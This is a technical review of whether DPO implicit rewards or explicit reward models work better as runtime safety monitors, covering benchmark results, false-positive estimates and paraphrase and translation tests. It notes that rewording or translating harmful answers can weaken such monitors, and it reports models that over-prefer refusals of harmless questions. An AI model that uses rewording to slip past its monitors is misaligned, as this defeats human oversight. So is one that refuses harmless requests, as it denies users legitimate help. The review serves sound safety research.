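*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) introduces a harder benchmark and uses it for a fairer comparison. Its pairs are meant to keep writing style from giving away the better response. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both responses, and the worse one contains an error. For harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful answers. Each response comes in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with headings, lists and bold type. Pairing every version of one response with every version of the other gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is easy if the better response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the worse response is more elaborate. Overall accuracy is the average across these three levels.

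Liu and colleagues then compared explicit reward models with DPO models from the Tulu 2.5 series, all with 13 billion parameters, in pairs trained on the same preference dataset. The DPO model scored higher for all four datasets, by 2.0 points for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (62.1% against 60.1%), 3.0 for StackExchange, 4.7 for Nectar and 5.3 for Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Without the reference model, the DPO model scored lower for all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model explains the advantage.

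Most of the lead came from chat, where the DPO models were 8 to 13 points ahead. On safety they ranged from 0.8 points behind to 5.8 points ahead, with large differences within the safety score. The benchmark has 284 requests to refuse and 157 harmless questions to answer, and the table gives the accuracy on each group, averaged over the three style levels.

| Training data | DPO, should refuse | DPO, should answer | Explicit, should refuse | Explicit, should answer |
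|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 94.5% | 58.5% | 89.2% | 65.5% |
| StackExchange | 71.7% | 66.3% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Nectar | 73.7% | 74.0% | 84.6% | 61.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 34.5% | 90.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% |

The training data mattered more than the reward formula. Across datasets, the DPO models' accuracy on requests that should be refused varied by 60 points, while the largest gap between a DPO model and its explicit counterpart was 21. The model trained on Anthropic's dialogues, which include labels for harmlessness, nearly always preferred refusals to harmful answers, while the one trained on Chatbot Arena votes usually preferred the harmful answer. A model's lean toward refusing or answering can also persist across benchmarks. StableLM 2 12B favored refusals on RewardBench and did so again here, scoring 91.9% on requests that should be refused and 38.5% on questions that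 should be answered.

These results roughly indicate how an alarm would perform if it fired whenever a refusal outscored the model's answer. A stock refusal is short and plain, so the closest match is the comparisons where the refusal is plainer in style. These are the hard comparisons for harmful requests and the easy ones for harmless questions. The DPO model trained on Anthropic's dialogues would have caught 98.0% of the harmful answers but also flagged 50.3% of the good answers to harmless questions. The Chatbot Arena model would have flagged only 1.3% of the good answers and caught 10.1% of the harmful ones.

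Tulu 2 13B had the best balance among the DPO models and would have caught 70.3% of harmful answers at a false positive rate of 2.6%. An explicit reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, would have caught 97.2% at 3.6%. The harmless questions all sound alarming, so false alarms would probably be rarer in ordinary traffic. But a working system needs a rate many times lower. The only obvious threshold to adjust is the margin by which the refusal's reward must exceed the answer's, and raising it would also let more harmful answers through.

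### RMGAP and newer reward models

More recent results favour explicit reward models. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. Each of its 1,097 test items has four responses in different styles and four prompts, each written to make a different response the best fit. In an item about armed robbery, a prompt from someone drafting legal documents calls for a terse, formal definition, while a prompt from someone preparing a workshop for teenagers calls for a chatty explanation. Zhou and Li measure how often the fitting response beats each of the others in pairs, and how often it beats all three, which they call best-of-N accuracy.

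| Model | Type | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | DPO | 54.5% | 29.9% |

The same four responses appear under every prompt, and each is the right choice for one prompt. A score that ranked them in the same order regardless of the prompt would therefore get exactly 50% in pairwise comparisons and 25% in best-of-N selection. The DPO models did only slightly better, so their scores depended little on which style the prompt called for. This is a concern for a monitor because whether a text is harmful often depends on the request it answers.

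RMGAP offers no direct evidence about harm, though. Its safety category tests how well models judge whether a response's style fits the prompt on topics that sound dangerous. Every prompt in the category is harmless, and Zhou and Li filtered out refusals. The Tulu 3 DPO model scored 55.0% in this category, and the Skywork model scored 73.2%.

### Why leaderboards can't isolate the formula

The DPO model led in the matched Tulu 2.5 pairs, and the explicit reward model led in the Tulu 3 pair. This may be partly because the benchmarks measure different skills. But the released models also differ in much more than how they compute a score. The Skywork and Tulu 3 models in RMGAP have different base models and training data. The two Tulu 3 models are a closer match because they share a base model, but they may not have been trained on the same preference pairs.

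Such differences can easily outweigh the formula. Two versions of Zephyr 7B, alpha and beta, differ only in how their developers filtered one preference dataset, yet alpha scored 74.3% on RewardBench's safety prompts and beta scored 61.0%. That 13-point difference is larger than the 7-point gap between the two Tulu 3 models on RMGAP. The Tulu 2 DPO models' safety scores also rose with size, from 73.3% at 7 billion parameters to 83.9% at 70 billion, although Qwen's chat models showed no such trend. Developers also commonly train explicit reward models for one pass over the data and DPO models for more than one.

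An operator can still use a leaderboard to find which available model judges best. But to learn whether the implicit reward is a worse score than an explicit one, researchers have to train both from the same base model and data, then test them on unfamiliar text.

### Changes of wording, format and length

A monitor's score should not change much when the same content is presented in a different form. *Reward Auditor* tests this for 26 reward models, using prompts from RM-Bench. For each prompt, it applies the logistic function to the difference between the two responses' scores to get the model's confidence in the better response. It then alters the text in ten ways and checks whether that confidence falls. Five of the changes affect the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five affect the responses, such as synonyms, translation, greater length or added formatting.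 The effect size is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the falls.

Only two of the 26 models are DPO models, and they behaved very differently on the chat prompts. Tulu 2 13B had no statistically significant loss of confidence under any of the ten changes, which was true of only three other models. SOLAR 10.7B was also stable when the prompts changed, but it lost confidence under all five changes to the responses. The effect size was 0.91 for added formatting, the largest for any model or change, and 0.77 for greater length. Two models are too few to show that DPO makes a score stable or fragile. Despite its stability, Tulu 2 13B chose the wrong response about a quarter of the time on chat pairs with matching styles.

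Length is the best-studied of these influences. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, measured its influence in 33 explicit reward models on RewardBench. The absolute correlation between response length and reward averaged 0.29. They fit a smooth curve of reward against length to a batch of scored responses and subtracted the curve's value from each score, which reduced the correlation to 0.02. The usual remedy, a flat penalty per character, only reduced it to 0.21, partly because the same penalty is too strong for some models and too weak for others. Combining the penalty with the curve gave the best accuracy on RewardBench, an average gain of 3.1 points.

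A monitor could use this correction without labels, because it needs only scores and lengths. Huang and colleagues report that a few hundred examples are enough, so an operator could fit the curve to ordinary traffic. But the method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length. That assumption often fails in safety, because a refusal is usually shorter than the harmful answer it replaces. Subtracting the effect of length could then remove part of the difference the monitor needs to detect.

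A second difficulty is specific to the implicit reward, which is a sum over tokens, so both its average and its spread grow with length. If the token scores varied independently, scores for 400-token answers would have twice the spread of scores for 100-token answers. The curve corrects only the average, so a single threshold for low scores would still flag long answers more often.

RM-Bench also shows that the bias can run in either direction in DPO models. The model trained on Nectar got 86.7% of easy comparisons right and 25.4% of hard ones, so it usually chose the more elaborate response. The model trained on Anthropic's dialogues got 53.6% of easy comparisons right and 69.6% of hard ones, so it leaned towards plainer text. An operator would have to measure each model's bias separately.

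### From pairwise accuracy to a false positive rate

An implicit reward can have high pairwise accuracy and still be useless as a safety monitor. In the earlier two-prompt example, its pairwise accuracy is 100%, yet no threshold flags the harmful answer without also flagging the mediocre harmless one. This problem never shows up in benchmarks because they only compare responses to the same prompt.

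Some of the data for a better test already exist, because Lambert and colleagues released the individual scores behind their RewardBench results. A researcher could pool a DPO model's scores across prompts, apply a single threshold, and count how many harmful and harmless responses fall below it. The result would apply to text the model didn't write, and scores for its own outputs might differ.

The benchmark is also too small to establish a very low false positive rate. If the monitor flagged none of the 250 good answers to alarming-sounding questions, the researcher could be 95% confident only that the rate on such questions is below 1.2%. Adding the better responses from the chat and reasoning categories would bring the total to about 2,500 and the limit to 0.12%, still more than twice the rate at which Anthropic's newer safeguard flags traffic. That limit is optimistic because the calculation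 assumes the responses are independent, and nearly a thousand of them solve the same 164 coding problems in six programming languages.

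## Implicit and explicit reward models trained on the same data

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic comparison of this kind. The researchers started both reward models from the same language model and trained them on the same preference pairs, the implicit one by DPO and the explicit one with an added output layer. They measured pairwise accuracy on unseen pairs from the training dataset (in-distribution) and on pairs from other datasets (out-of-distribution).

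The language models were Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, all already tuned to follow instructions. One training set was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 chose the better responses. The other two, Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, have human labels. Lin and colleagues tested each trained model on five datasets outside its training data: the other two training sets, Nectar, WebGPT (answers researched on the web) and a set of summaries. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

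The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the in-distribution comparisons, which is practically a tie, and in over 90% of the out-of-distribution ones. Out-of-distribution, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at most. The table averages the results over the three training sets.

| Starting model | In-distribution, implicit | In-distribution, explicit | Out-of-distribution, implicit | Out-of-distribution, explicit |
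|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

When the data changed, the implicit reward fell by 13 points on average and the explicit model by 10, so both drops were much larger than the gap between the two. The gap was smaller for Gemma-7B than for Gemma-2B, but it was more than 3 points for Mistral-7B, which is about the same size as Gemma-7B, so these results don't clearly show that the gap shrinks as models grow. Lin and colleagues tested no larger models, and all their data were in English.

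The explicit model's lead was also less consistent on individual datasets. For Gemma-2B, the implicit reward was ahead in 4 of the 15 out-of-distribution tests, though never by more than 1.3 points. Its largest deficit in these tests was 5 points, when it was trained on Anthropic's dialogues and tested on Nectar's chat responses.

### Prompt shift and response shift

Moving to another dataset changes both the prompts and the responses, so Lin and colleagues also tried to change one at a time, using Gemma-2B. To test prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with the same group of people labelling both. To test response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback, had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses to its validation prompts, and had GPT-4 label the new pairs by UltraFeedback's original procedure. The explicit model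 was more accurate under both shifts.

A runtime monitor is exposed to prompt shift when users bring new topics or jailbreaks. It is exposed to response shift when the developer changes the deployed model, because it then scores text from a different model. After such a change, an operator who relies on the implicit reward can either keep the old policy and reference model as a separate scorer, which exposes the score to response shift, or compute the log-ratio from the new policy, which produces a new score that needs a new threshold.

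Response shift can exist before the first update. UltraFeedback's responses come from many language models, so a policy tuned on it is trained on other models' responses and then scores its own.

### Scoring a model's own answers

Lin and colleagues also used each reward to improve a model, which required scoring new output. They tuned Gemma-2B by DPO on UltraFeedback and had it write eight answers to each prompt in a new set. A reward model scored the answers, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a new preference pair, and they ran another round of DPO on these pairs. They measured progress by the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

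The win rate was 10.09% after the initial DPO. Choosing the pairs with the implicit reward raised it to 11.02% after one round and 11.13% after two, while choosing them with the explicit reward model raised it to 13.56% and 13.86%.

The first round with the implicit reward closely resembles runtime monitoring, because the log-ratio scores answers from the same policy that defines it. The log-ratio evidently carried some information about those answers, but it produced less than a third of the improvement that the explicit model did. Choosing among eight answers to one prompt is also easier than monitoring, because the prompt constant cancels. The result comes from a single 2-billion-parameter model, and a win rate measures the quality of the scores only indirectly.

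### Two studies of summaries

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) found a gap on a single task in an earlier study, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They reproduced OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained explicit reward models and DPO models on the same 92,858 pairs in the same order, with four random seeds. The DPO models had lower validation accuracy than the explicit reward models at every size and with every seed.

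The explicit models' accuracy rose with size, from 62.8% to 66.9% to 68.9%. These figures already include some response shift, because the training pairs cover 47 combinations of the systems that wrote the two summaries, while the validation pairs cover 241. Prompt shift had little further effect on the explicit models. At every size, their accuracy on news summaries was within half a point of their accuracy on Reddit summaries.

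Using the same settings for both methods, as Huang and colleagues did, does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the best settings can differ. Lin and colleagues chose settings for each method separately and trained DPO for two passes over the data and the explicit models for one. When they tried different settings on Gemma-7B, DPO's validation accuracy ranged from 78.1% to 80.5%, a range almost as wide as the average out-of-distribution gap.

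*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the summarisation comparison with Pythia models and three seeds. It also added a third kind of reward model, an implicit reward trained without a reference model, whose score is the policy's log-probability for the response. On held-out pairs, the explicit model was the most accurate, followed by the reference-free reward and then the ordinary DPO reward.

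This is consistent with the benchmark results on leaving out the reference model, because those evaluators removed it from models that had trained with it, whereas Swamy and colleagues left it out from the start.

Swamy and colleagues also drew several summaries of each post from a policy and kept the one with the highest score. The same ranking of the three reward models emerged as the number of summaries grew. Selecting summaries with the DPO reward could still improve on its own policy's typical output, which is further evidence that the log-ratio carries some information about text the policy wrote.

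They also found that an explicit model much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as one of the same size. If that held for harm detection, a small explicit model could replace the much larger reference model and reduce the compute needed for monitoring. But the result may not carry over, because summaries are short and fairly easy to judge, and accuracy rose with model size in the earlier Pythia study.

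### Where later results disagree

Razin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback's own test set, the explicit models averaged 75.2% accuracy and the implicit rewards 64.6%, whereas Lin and colleagues had found a tie. Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the implicit reward's greater dependence on particular words. On mathematics and code, however, the implicit rewards did better, with 72.0% accuracy against 62.1% for the explicit models.

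Lin and colleagues also tested on mathematics and code, which make up the reasoning section of RewardBench. After training on UltraFeedback, their implicit Gemma-2B scored 71.7% there, close to the newer average, while the explicit version scored 83.0%. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit version scored 73.6% and the explicit one 62.0%. The explicit model therefore has no reliable advantage on unfamiliar subjects. DPO also outscored the explicit model in the matched Tulu 2.5 comparison on RM-Bench.

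Both methods may fail to transfer if the training data are narrow. When Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics alone, both kinds of reward model reached 97% accuracy on held-out mathematics problems. On chat and code, the explicit models averaged 50.5% and the implicit ones 51.7%, barely better than guessing.

In *Exploring DPO's Implicit Reward*, a further replication, Shamima has released matched models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B but no accuracy results yet. The release notes describe two mistakes that are easy to make. The training software dropped overlong examples for the explicit model but shortened them for DPO, so the explicit model trained on 7,520 pairs and the DPO model on 8,000. The software can also use the original base model as the reference instead of the fine-tuned one, without warning, which changes every implicit reward.

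### From pairs to a single threshold

A 3-point difference in pairwise accuracy is hard to translate into a difference in how many harmful outputs a monitor would catch. For a rough conversion, suppose that a monitor separated harmful from harmless outputs across all prompts as well as these models separated pairs, and that the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width. At a 5% false positive rate, a monitor with the average in-distribution accuracy of 77% would then catch about 27% of harmful outputs. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model would catch about 15% and the implicit reward about 12%. Neither would be much use as an alarm, and most of the drop from 27% to 12% comes from the shift in data.

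The first assumption is generous, especially for the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues measured the average difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt, in units of the standard deviation of all rewards in the dataset. On UltraFeedback, it was 1.01 for the explicit models and 0.81 for the implicit ones. Two values drawn at random from a bell curve differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. If the rewards roughly follow a bell curve, differences between prompts account for about a fifth of the variance in the explicit rewards and about half of the variance in the implicit ones.

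Some of that variation may occur because the model answers some prompts better than others. But the missing prompt constant and differences in answer length would also produce it, and a single threshold can't separate these causes. This problem is a stronger reason to prefer an explicit model for an alarm than the 3-point gap in accuracy, although the evidence for it is an average over six small models.

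### Accuracy on safety data

Most labels in these studies record general preferences, such as which answer is more helpful or better written. The main exception is Anthropic's dialogues, where some labels concern harmlessness. Models trained on other data did poorly on these dialogues. After training on UltraFeedback, Gemma-2B reached 56.8% accuracy with the implicit reward and 58.0% with the explicit model. After training on Chatbot Arena, it reached 52.4% and 54.2%. Part of the reason is that the dialogues are hard to judge, since even models trained on them reached only 71% to 75%.

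Newer DPO models show the same drop in accuracy. Im and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and measured 80.7% accuracy on that dataset but 55.1% on Anthropic's dialogues. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the figures were 71.1% and 53.3%. They trained no explicit reward models for comparison.

RewardBench's safety pairs test refusal more directly. Lin and colleagues report these scores for Gemma-2B:

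| Training data | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 33.3% | 37.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Helpful and Harmless | 68.2% | 74.1% |

The explicit model scores higher each time, but the comparison may be uneven. The explicit model's scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of RewardBench's 740 safety pairs, while the implicit scores do not, so the DPO models may have been tested on fewer pairs.

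The best implicit score is only about 2 points above the 66% that a judge would get by always preferring refusals. The models trained on Chatbot Arena chose the wrong response about two thirds of the time, so an alarm built on either of them would tend to flag the safer answer. Changing the training data changed the implicit reward's score by 35 points, while switching to an explicit model changed the score by at most 6.

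## Paraphrase and translation tests of the implicit reward

A common explanation for the implicit reward's lower accuracy is that DPO trains one model to both write and judge answers, while an explicit reward model only has to judge them. Raising an answer's implicit reward also makes the policy more likely to write it, so the policy would seem to need to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. Since writing a good answer is often harder than checking one, the implicit reward should be less accurate.

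Razin and colleagues reject this explanation in their 2025 comparison of the two kinds of reward model. They argue that the implicit reward depends heavily on the exact words of an answer, while the explicit reward depends on the language model's internal representation of the whole answer. If they are right, rewording a harmful answer could hide it from a monitor based on the implicit reward.

### Judging without generating

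Their first theorem shows that a policy's implicit reward can perfectly separate correct answers from wrong ones even when the policy almost never produces a correct answer. The proof takes any reference model, multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), leaves the wrong answers unchanged, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The implicit reward of every correct answer is then exactly δ above that of every wrong answer to the same prompt, but the policy's chance of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If the reference model succeeds once in a billion attempts and δ/β is 5, the factor is 148 and the policy succeeds about once in seven million attempts.

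The same construction applies to refusals. Suppose a reference model refuses a harmful request one time in a thousand, and tuning multiplies the odds of a refusal by 148. The policy still complies 87% of the time, but its log-ratio for refusing is 5 higher than its log-ratio for complying. This is encouraging for a monitor, because the score can contain a preference that the model's behaviour rarely shows. A fixed threshold would still miss the compliant answer, whose log-ratio is only −0.14, so the operator would again have to compare the answer with a refusal.

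Razin and colleagues tested the theorem on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt described a network of ten points. The preferred response listed the points in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that did not. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B on 1,000 pairs and tested them on 200 more.

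The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, and the explicit model 98.0%. When the researchers sampled one answer from the DPO policy for each training and test prompt, none was a Hamiltonian cycle. Together, these results are good evidence that learning to judge doesn't require learning to generate. The experiment doesn't test unfamiliar wording, though, because the test answers use the same ten numbers as the training answers.

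The difficulty of generation may still affect the quality of the tuned policy. Swamy and colleagues use it to explain why DPO often produces worse policies than reinforcement learning does. Razin and colleagues accept that this explanation may be right, and their objection concerns only the accuracy of the two reward models.

### How one training step changes other scores

To find a better explanation, they calculated how training on one preference pair changes the reward of a different answer. Before predicting each token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden representation. Texts with similar meanings often have similar representations. In the calculation, these representations stay fixed and training changes only the last layer of each reward model.

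For the explicit model, write h(x, y) for the representation of a prompt and its complete response. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. After one training step on a pair y⁺ and y⁻, the reward of another response y′ to a prompt x′ changes by

η · g · ⟨ h(x′, y′), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ⟩

Here η is the step size, and g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ranking of the pair. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, so it is large when the vectors point in similar directions. The reward of y′ therefore rises if its representation is more aligned with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. The wording of the responses affects this change only through their representations.

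For the implicit reward, the calculation compares every token a in y′ with every token b in the preferred response. It takes the dot product of the representations of the text before each token, then multiplies it by a weight:

ρ = [1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0] − P(a in b's place) − P(b in a's place) + overlap

The overlap term measures how closely the model's predictions at the two positions agree. The calculation adds up these weighted products for the preferred response, subtracts the corresponding sum for the rejected response, and multiplies the result by η · g · β².

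The weight is positive when the two tokens match. When they differ, it can be negative, and it tends to be negative if each token would have been likely in the other's place. This is often true of synonyms, so training on one wording of a good answer can lower the reward of another wording.

To see the difference, suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers. The training data ranks "No" above "Yes" and doesn't include the other two, "Never" and "Sure". Suppose also that the explicit model represents each answer as a single number for how strongly the answer refuses: 1 for "No", 0.9 for "Never", −0.9 for "Sure" and −1 for "Yes". The table gives the changes after one step, without the constant factors. Only changes in the same column are comparable.

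| Answer | Starting probability | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.4 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Never | 0.3 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| Yes | 0.2 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Sure | 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.8 |

The explicit model treats "Never" like "No" and "Sure" like "Yes", but the implicit reward treats "Never" and "Sure" alike. The training step raises the output layer's raw score for "No" by one unit, lowers the score for "Yes" by one unit, and leaves the other two unchanged. Because "No" started out more likely than "Yes", raising it adds more probability than lowering "Yes" removes. Keeping the total probability at one therefore subtracts 0.2 from the change in every answer's log-probability.

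If "Yes" had started at 0.4 and "No" at 0.2, as in a model that usually complies, "Never" and "Sure" would both have gained 0.2. The step would then have punished "Yes" and slightly rewarded "Sure", even though both express compliance.

A second theorem extends this to a whole training run. It assumes fixed representations, one-token training responses and a training set that both models can fit perfectly. On pairs of one-token responses that never appeared in training, the implicit reward is right exactly 50% of the time, with ties counting half, however long training lasts. The explicit model can do much better if its representations separate good answers from bad ones. Razin and colleagues contrast this theorem with an earlier one by Im and Li, which shows that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training.

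Real training also changes the representations, which adds hard-to-interpret terms to the formulas. So the theorem gives a reason to expect trouble with new wording, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

### A test with a few fixed phrases

The first such experiment used prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. The preferred training responses expressed agreement with four fixed phrases, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected responses expressed disagreement with four others, such as "My judgement: no". Razin and colleagues trained reward models from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, then tested them on new phrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

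Both kinds of reward model ranked all the original responses correctly. On the new phrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. They nearly always ranked disagreement higher, whereas simply failing to recognise the new wording would have given about 50% accuracy. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

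The choice of phrases may partly explain why the result was so extreme. Two of the four rejected training responses begin with "My" and none of the preferred ones do, so training would tend to make "My" an unlikely opening. Both new phrases for agreement begin with "My", and other phrases might have scored much higher. This explanation would still support the proposed mechanism, since a shared opening word would have outweighed the meaning of the answer.

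### Rewording and translating ordinary answers

The main experiment is the UltraFeedback comparison already described, which used six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 pairs with three random seeds, giving 18 matched comparisons on each test set. They then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the responses in 200 test pairs with as little of the original wording as possible, and separately translate them into French and Spanish, leaving the prompts in English.

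The rewording seems to have preserved the meaning. The researchers checked 40 of the 400 reworded responses by hand and found one invalid. GPT-5 mini checked all 400 and flagged nine.

The table gives the average accuracy on each test set and the number of comparisons each kind of model won. Differences of up to one point count as ties.

| Test set | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit wins | Ties | Implicit wins |
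|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, unchanged | 75.2% | 64.6% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7% | 57.9% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0 | 5 | 13 |

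The explicit models were more accurate on all four versions of UltraFeedback, but translation hurt them more. Rewording lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount for both kinds of model, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit rewards. Translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for the explicit models and only 3 to 3.5 for the implicit rewards.

The implicit rewards' accuracy started closer to chance, so these drops are easier to compare as shares of the accuracy above chance. After rewording, the implicit rewards kept 54% of their above-chance accuracy, less than the explicit models, which kept about 74%. After translation, the implicit rewards kept 77% to 79%, more than the explicit models' 58% to 64%.

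Razin and colleagues instead regard even the unchanged test set as a mild shift in wording, because its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. On this view, much of the implicit reward's drop in accuracy occurred before anyone reworded the responses. This would explain the 10.6-point gap on unchanged responses, although Lin and colleagues found almost no gap on the same dataset. The small training set, 2,000 of UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 pairs, may have contributed, since a model trained on more pairs would have seen more wordings.

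The run trained only on mathematics gives stronger evidence. It used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from RewardMATH, and both kinds of model did equally well on held-out RewardMATH pairs. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which cover the same subject in different wording, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%. The explicit models scored higher in all 18 comparisons.

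The explicit score is suspiciously high, because models this small are unlikely to check mathematical reasoning almost perfectly. They may have learned a stylistic difference between correct and incorrect solutions that happened to hold in both datasets. If so, the result shows only that explicit models are better at applying a learned cue to new wording, not that they understand the solutions.

The implicit reward was clearly better on some unfamiliar subjects. It led on RewardBench's mathematics and code, as the table shows, and after training on mathematics it led on code by 74.0% to 60.4%. The analysis of wording doesn't explain these leads, and Razin and colleagues leave them as an open question.

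Experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ruled out two other explanations for the gap on reworded text. The first was that an explicit reward model normally uses only the representation of the complete response, whereas the implicit reward also depends on representations of unfinished text. The explicit model kept its advantage when it used the average of the representations from every position in the response. The second explanation was the implicit reward's use of a reference model, but training it without one didn't remove the explicit model's advantage either.

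They also trained a third kind of reward model, which prompts the language model to judge whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It scored 71.4% on the unchanged UltraFeedback pairs, 66.7% on the reworded ones, 66.0% on the French ones, and 67.2% on the Spanish ones. Its reward is also a token probability, but the token is a verdict on the answer, not part of it. The weakness therefore seems to come from scoring the answer's own words rather than from using probabilities.

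### Reward margins and a single threshold

The explicit models also had a larger reward margin, the average difference between the two rewards in a pair, on every test set. On reworded UltraFeedback, the margin was 0.95 standard deviations for the explicit models and 0.73 for the implicit rewards. Razin and colleagues care about margins because reinforcement learning progresses slowly when different answers to a prompt earn nearly the same reward.

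The margins and accuracies together give a rough estimate of the AUROC for separating good responses from bad ones across different prompts. The estimates below assume that rewards and reward differences are normally distributed, and they use averages over the six models.

| Test set | Explicit, pairwise accuracy | Explicit, estimated AUROC | Implicit, pairwise accuracy | Implicit, estimated AUROC |
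|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, unchanged | 75.2% | 0.70 | 64.6% | 0.60 |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7% | 0.65 | 57.9% | 0.55 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 0.51 | 73.7% | 0.70 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 0.58 | 83.0% | 0.58 |

The implicit reward had its highest pairwise accuracy on code, but the margin was only 0.32 standard deviations, so a single threshold across all the coding problems would do little better than guessing. On reworded chat responses, the implicit reward would be nearly useless as an alarm for bad answers, and the explicit models would also be weak.

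### Other evidence on translation

Translation matters for a monitor because developers often collect preference data mostly in English while people use the model in many languages. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a Llama-3-8B model tuned by DPO on English UltraFeedback. The model wrote ten answers to each prompt in five languages, and the answers were scored by the implicit reward minus a length penalty.

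They tried three ways of scoring the non-English answers. The first used the prompt in the answer's language. The second used the English prompt with an added instruction to reply in the other language. The third used the English prompt and had the language model translate the answer into English. For comparison, they scored the answers with an explicit 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The table shows how often each score agreed with GPT-4o about which of two answers was better.

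| Score | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, prompt in the answer's language | 71% | 56% | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| Implicit, English prompt | 71% | 61% | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Implicit, answer translated into English | 71% | 46% | 47% | 46% | 48% |
| Explicit model | 65% | 62% | 61% | 62% | 63% |

The monitor lost most of its signal outside English when the prompt and answer were left untranslated, which is the most natural way to run it. Translating the answer into English reduced accuracy to about chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorted the answers. Another possible cause is that it replaced the policy's own wording with wording the policy was unlikely to generate. Translating only the prompt into English worked much better, and an operator could do this in a live system.

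Each of these figures is based on 100 pairs, so it could easily be off by several points. The comparison also favours the English-prompt score, because each pair consisted of the answers that this score had ranked best and worst out of ten. Still, two rounds of DPO on pairs chosen by this score raised the model's average length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo across the five languages from 12.3% to 18.2%.

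A broader test did not find that translation hurts implicit rewards more than explicit ones. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated most of RewardBench, both prompts and responses, into 23 languages. Explicit reward models and DPO models each lost more than 8% of their accuracy on average, while language models that judged the answers by writing a verdict lost 3%. The top ten models included one DPO model, Tulu 2 13B, which lost 11.5 points on the safety pairs, and two explicit reward models, which lost 3.4 and 11.7 points.

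The models had different training data, so this test can't isolate the effect of the reward formula. It does show how much a monitor's quality could vary with the user's language. Tulu 2 13B's overall accuracy ranged from 73.6% in German to 57.5% in Persian. An explicit reward model of the same size from the related Tulu 2.5 series varied more, from 75.2% in Portuguese to 56.3% in Hindi.

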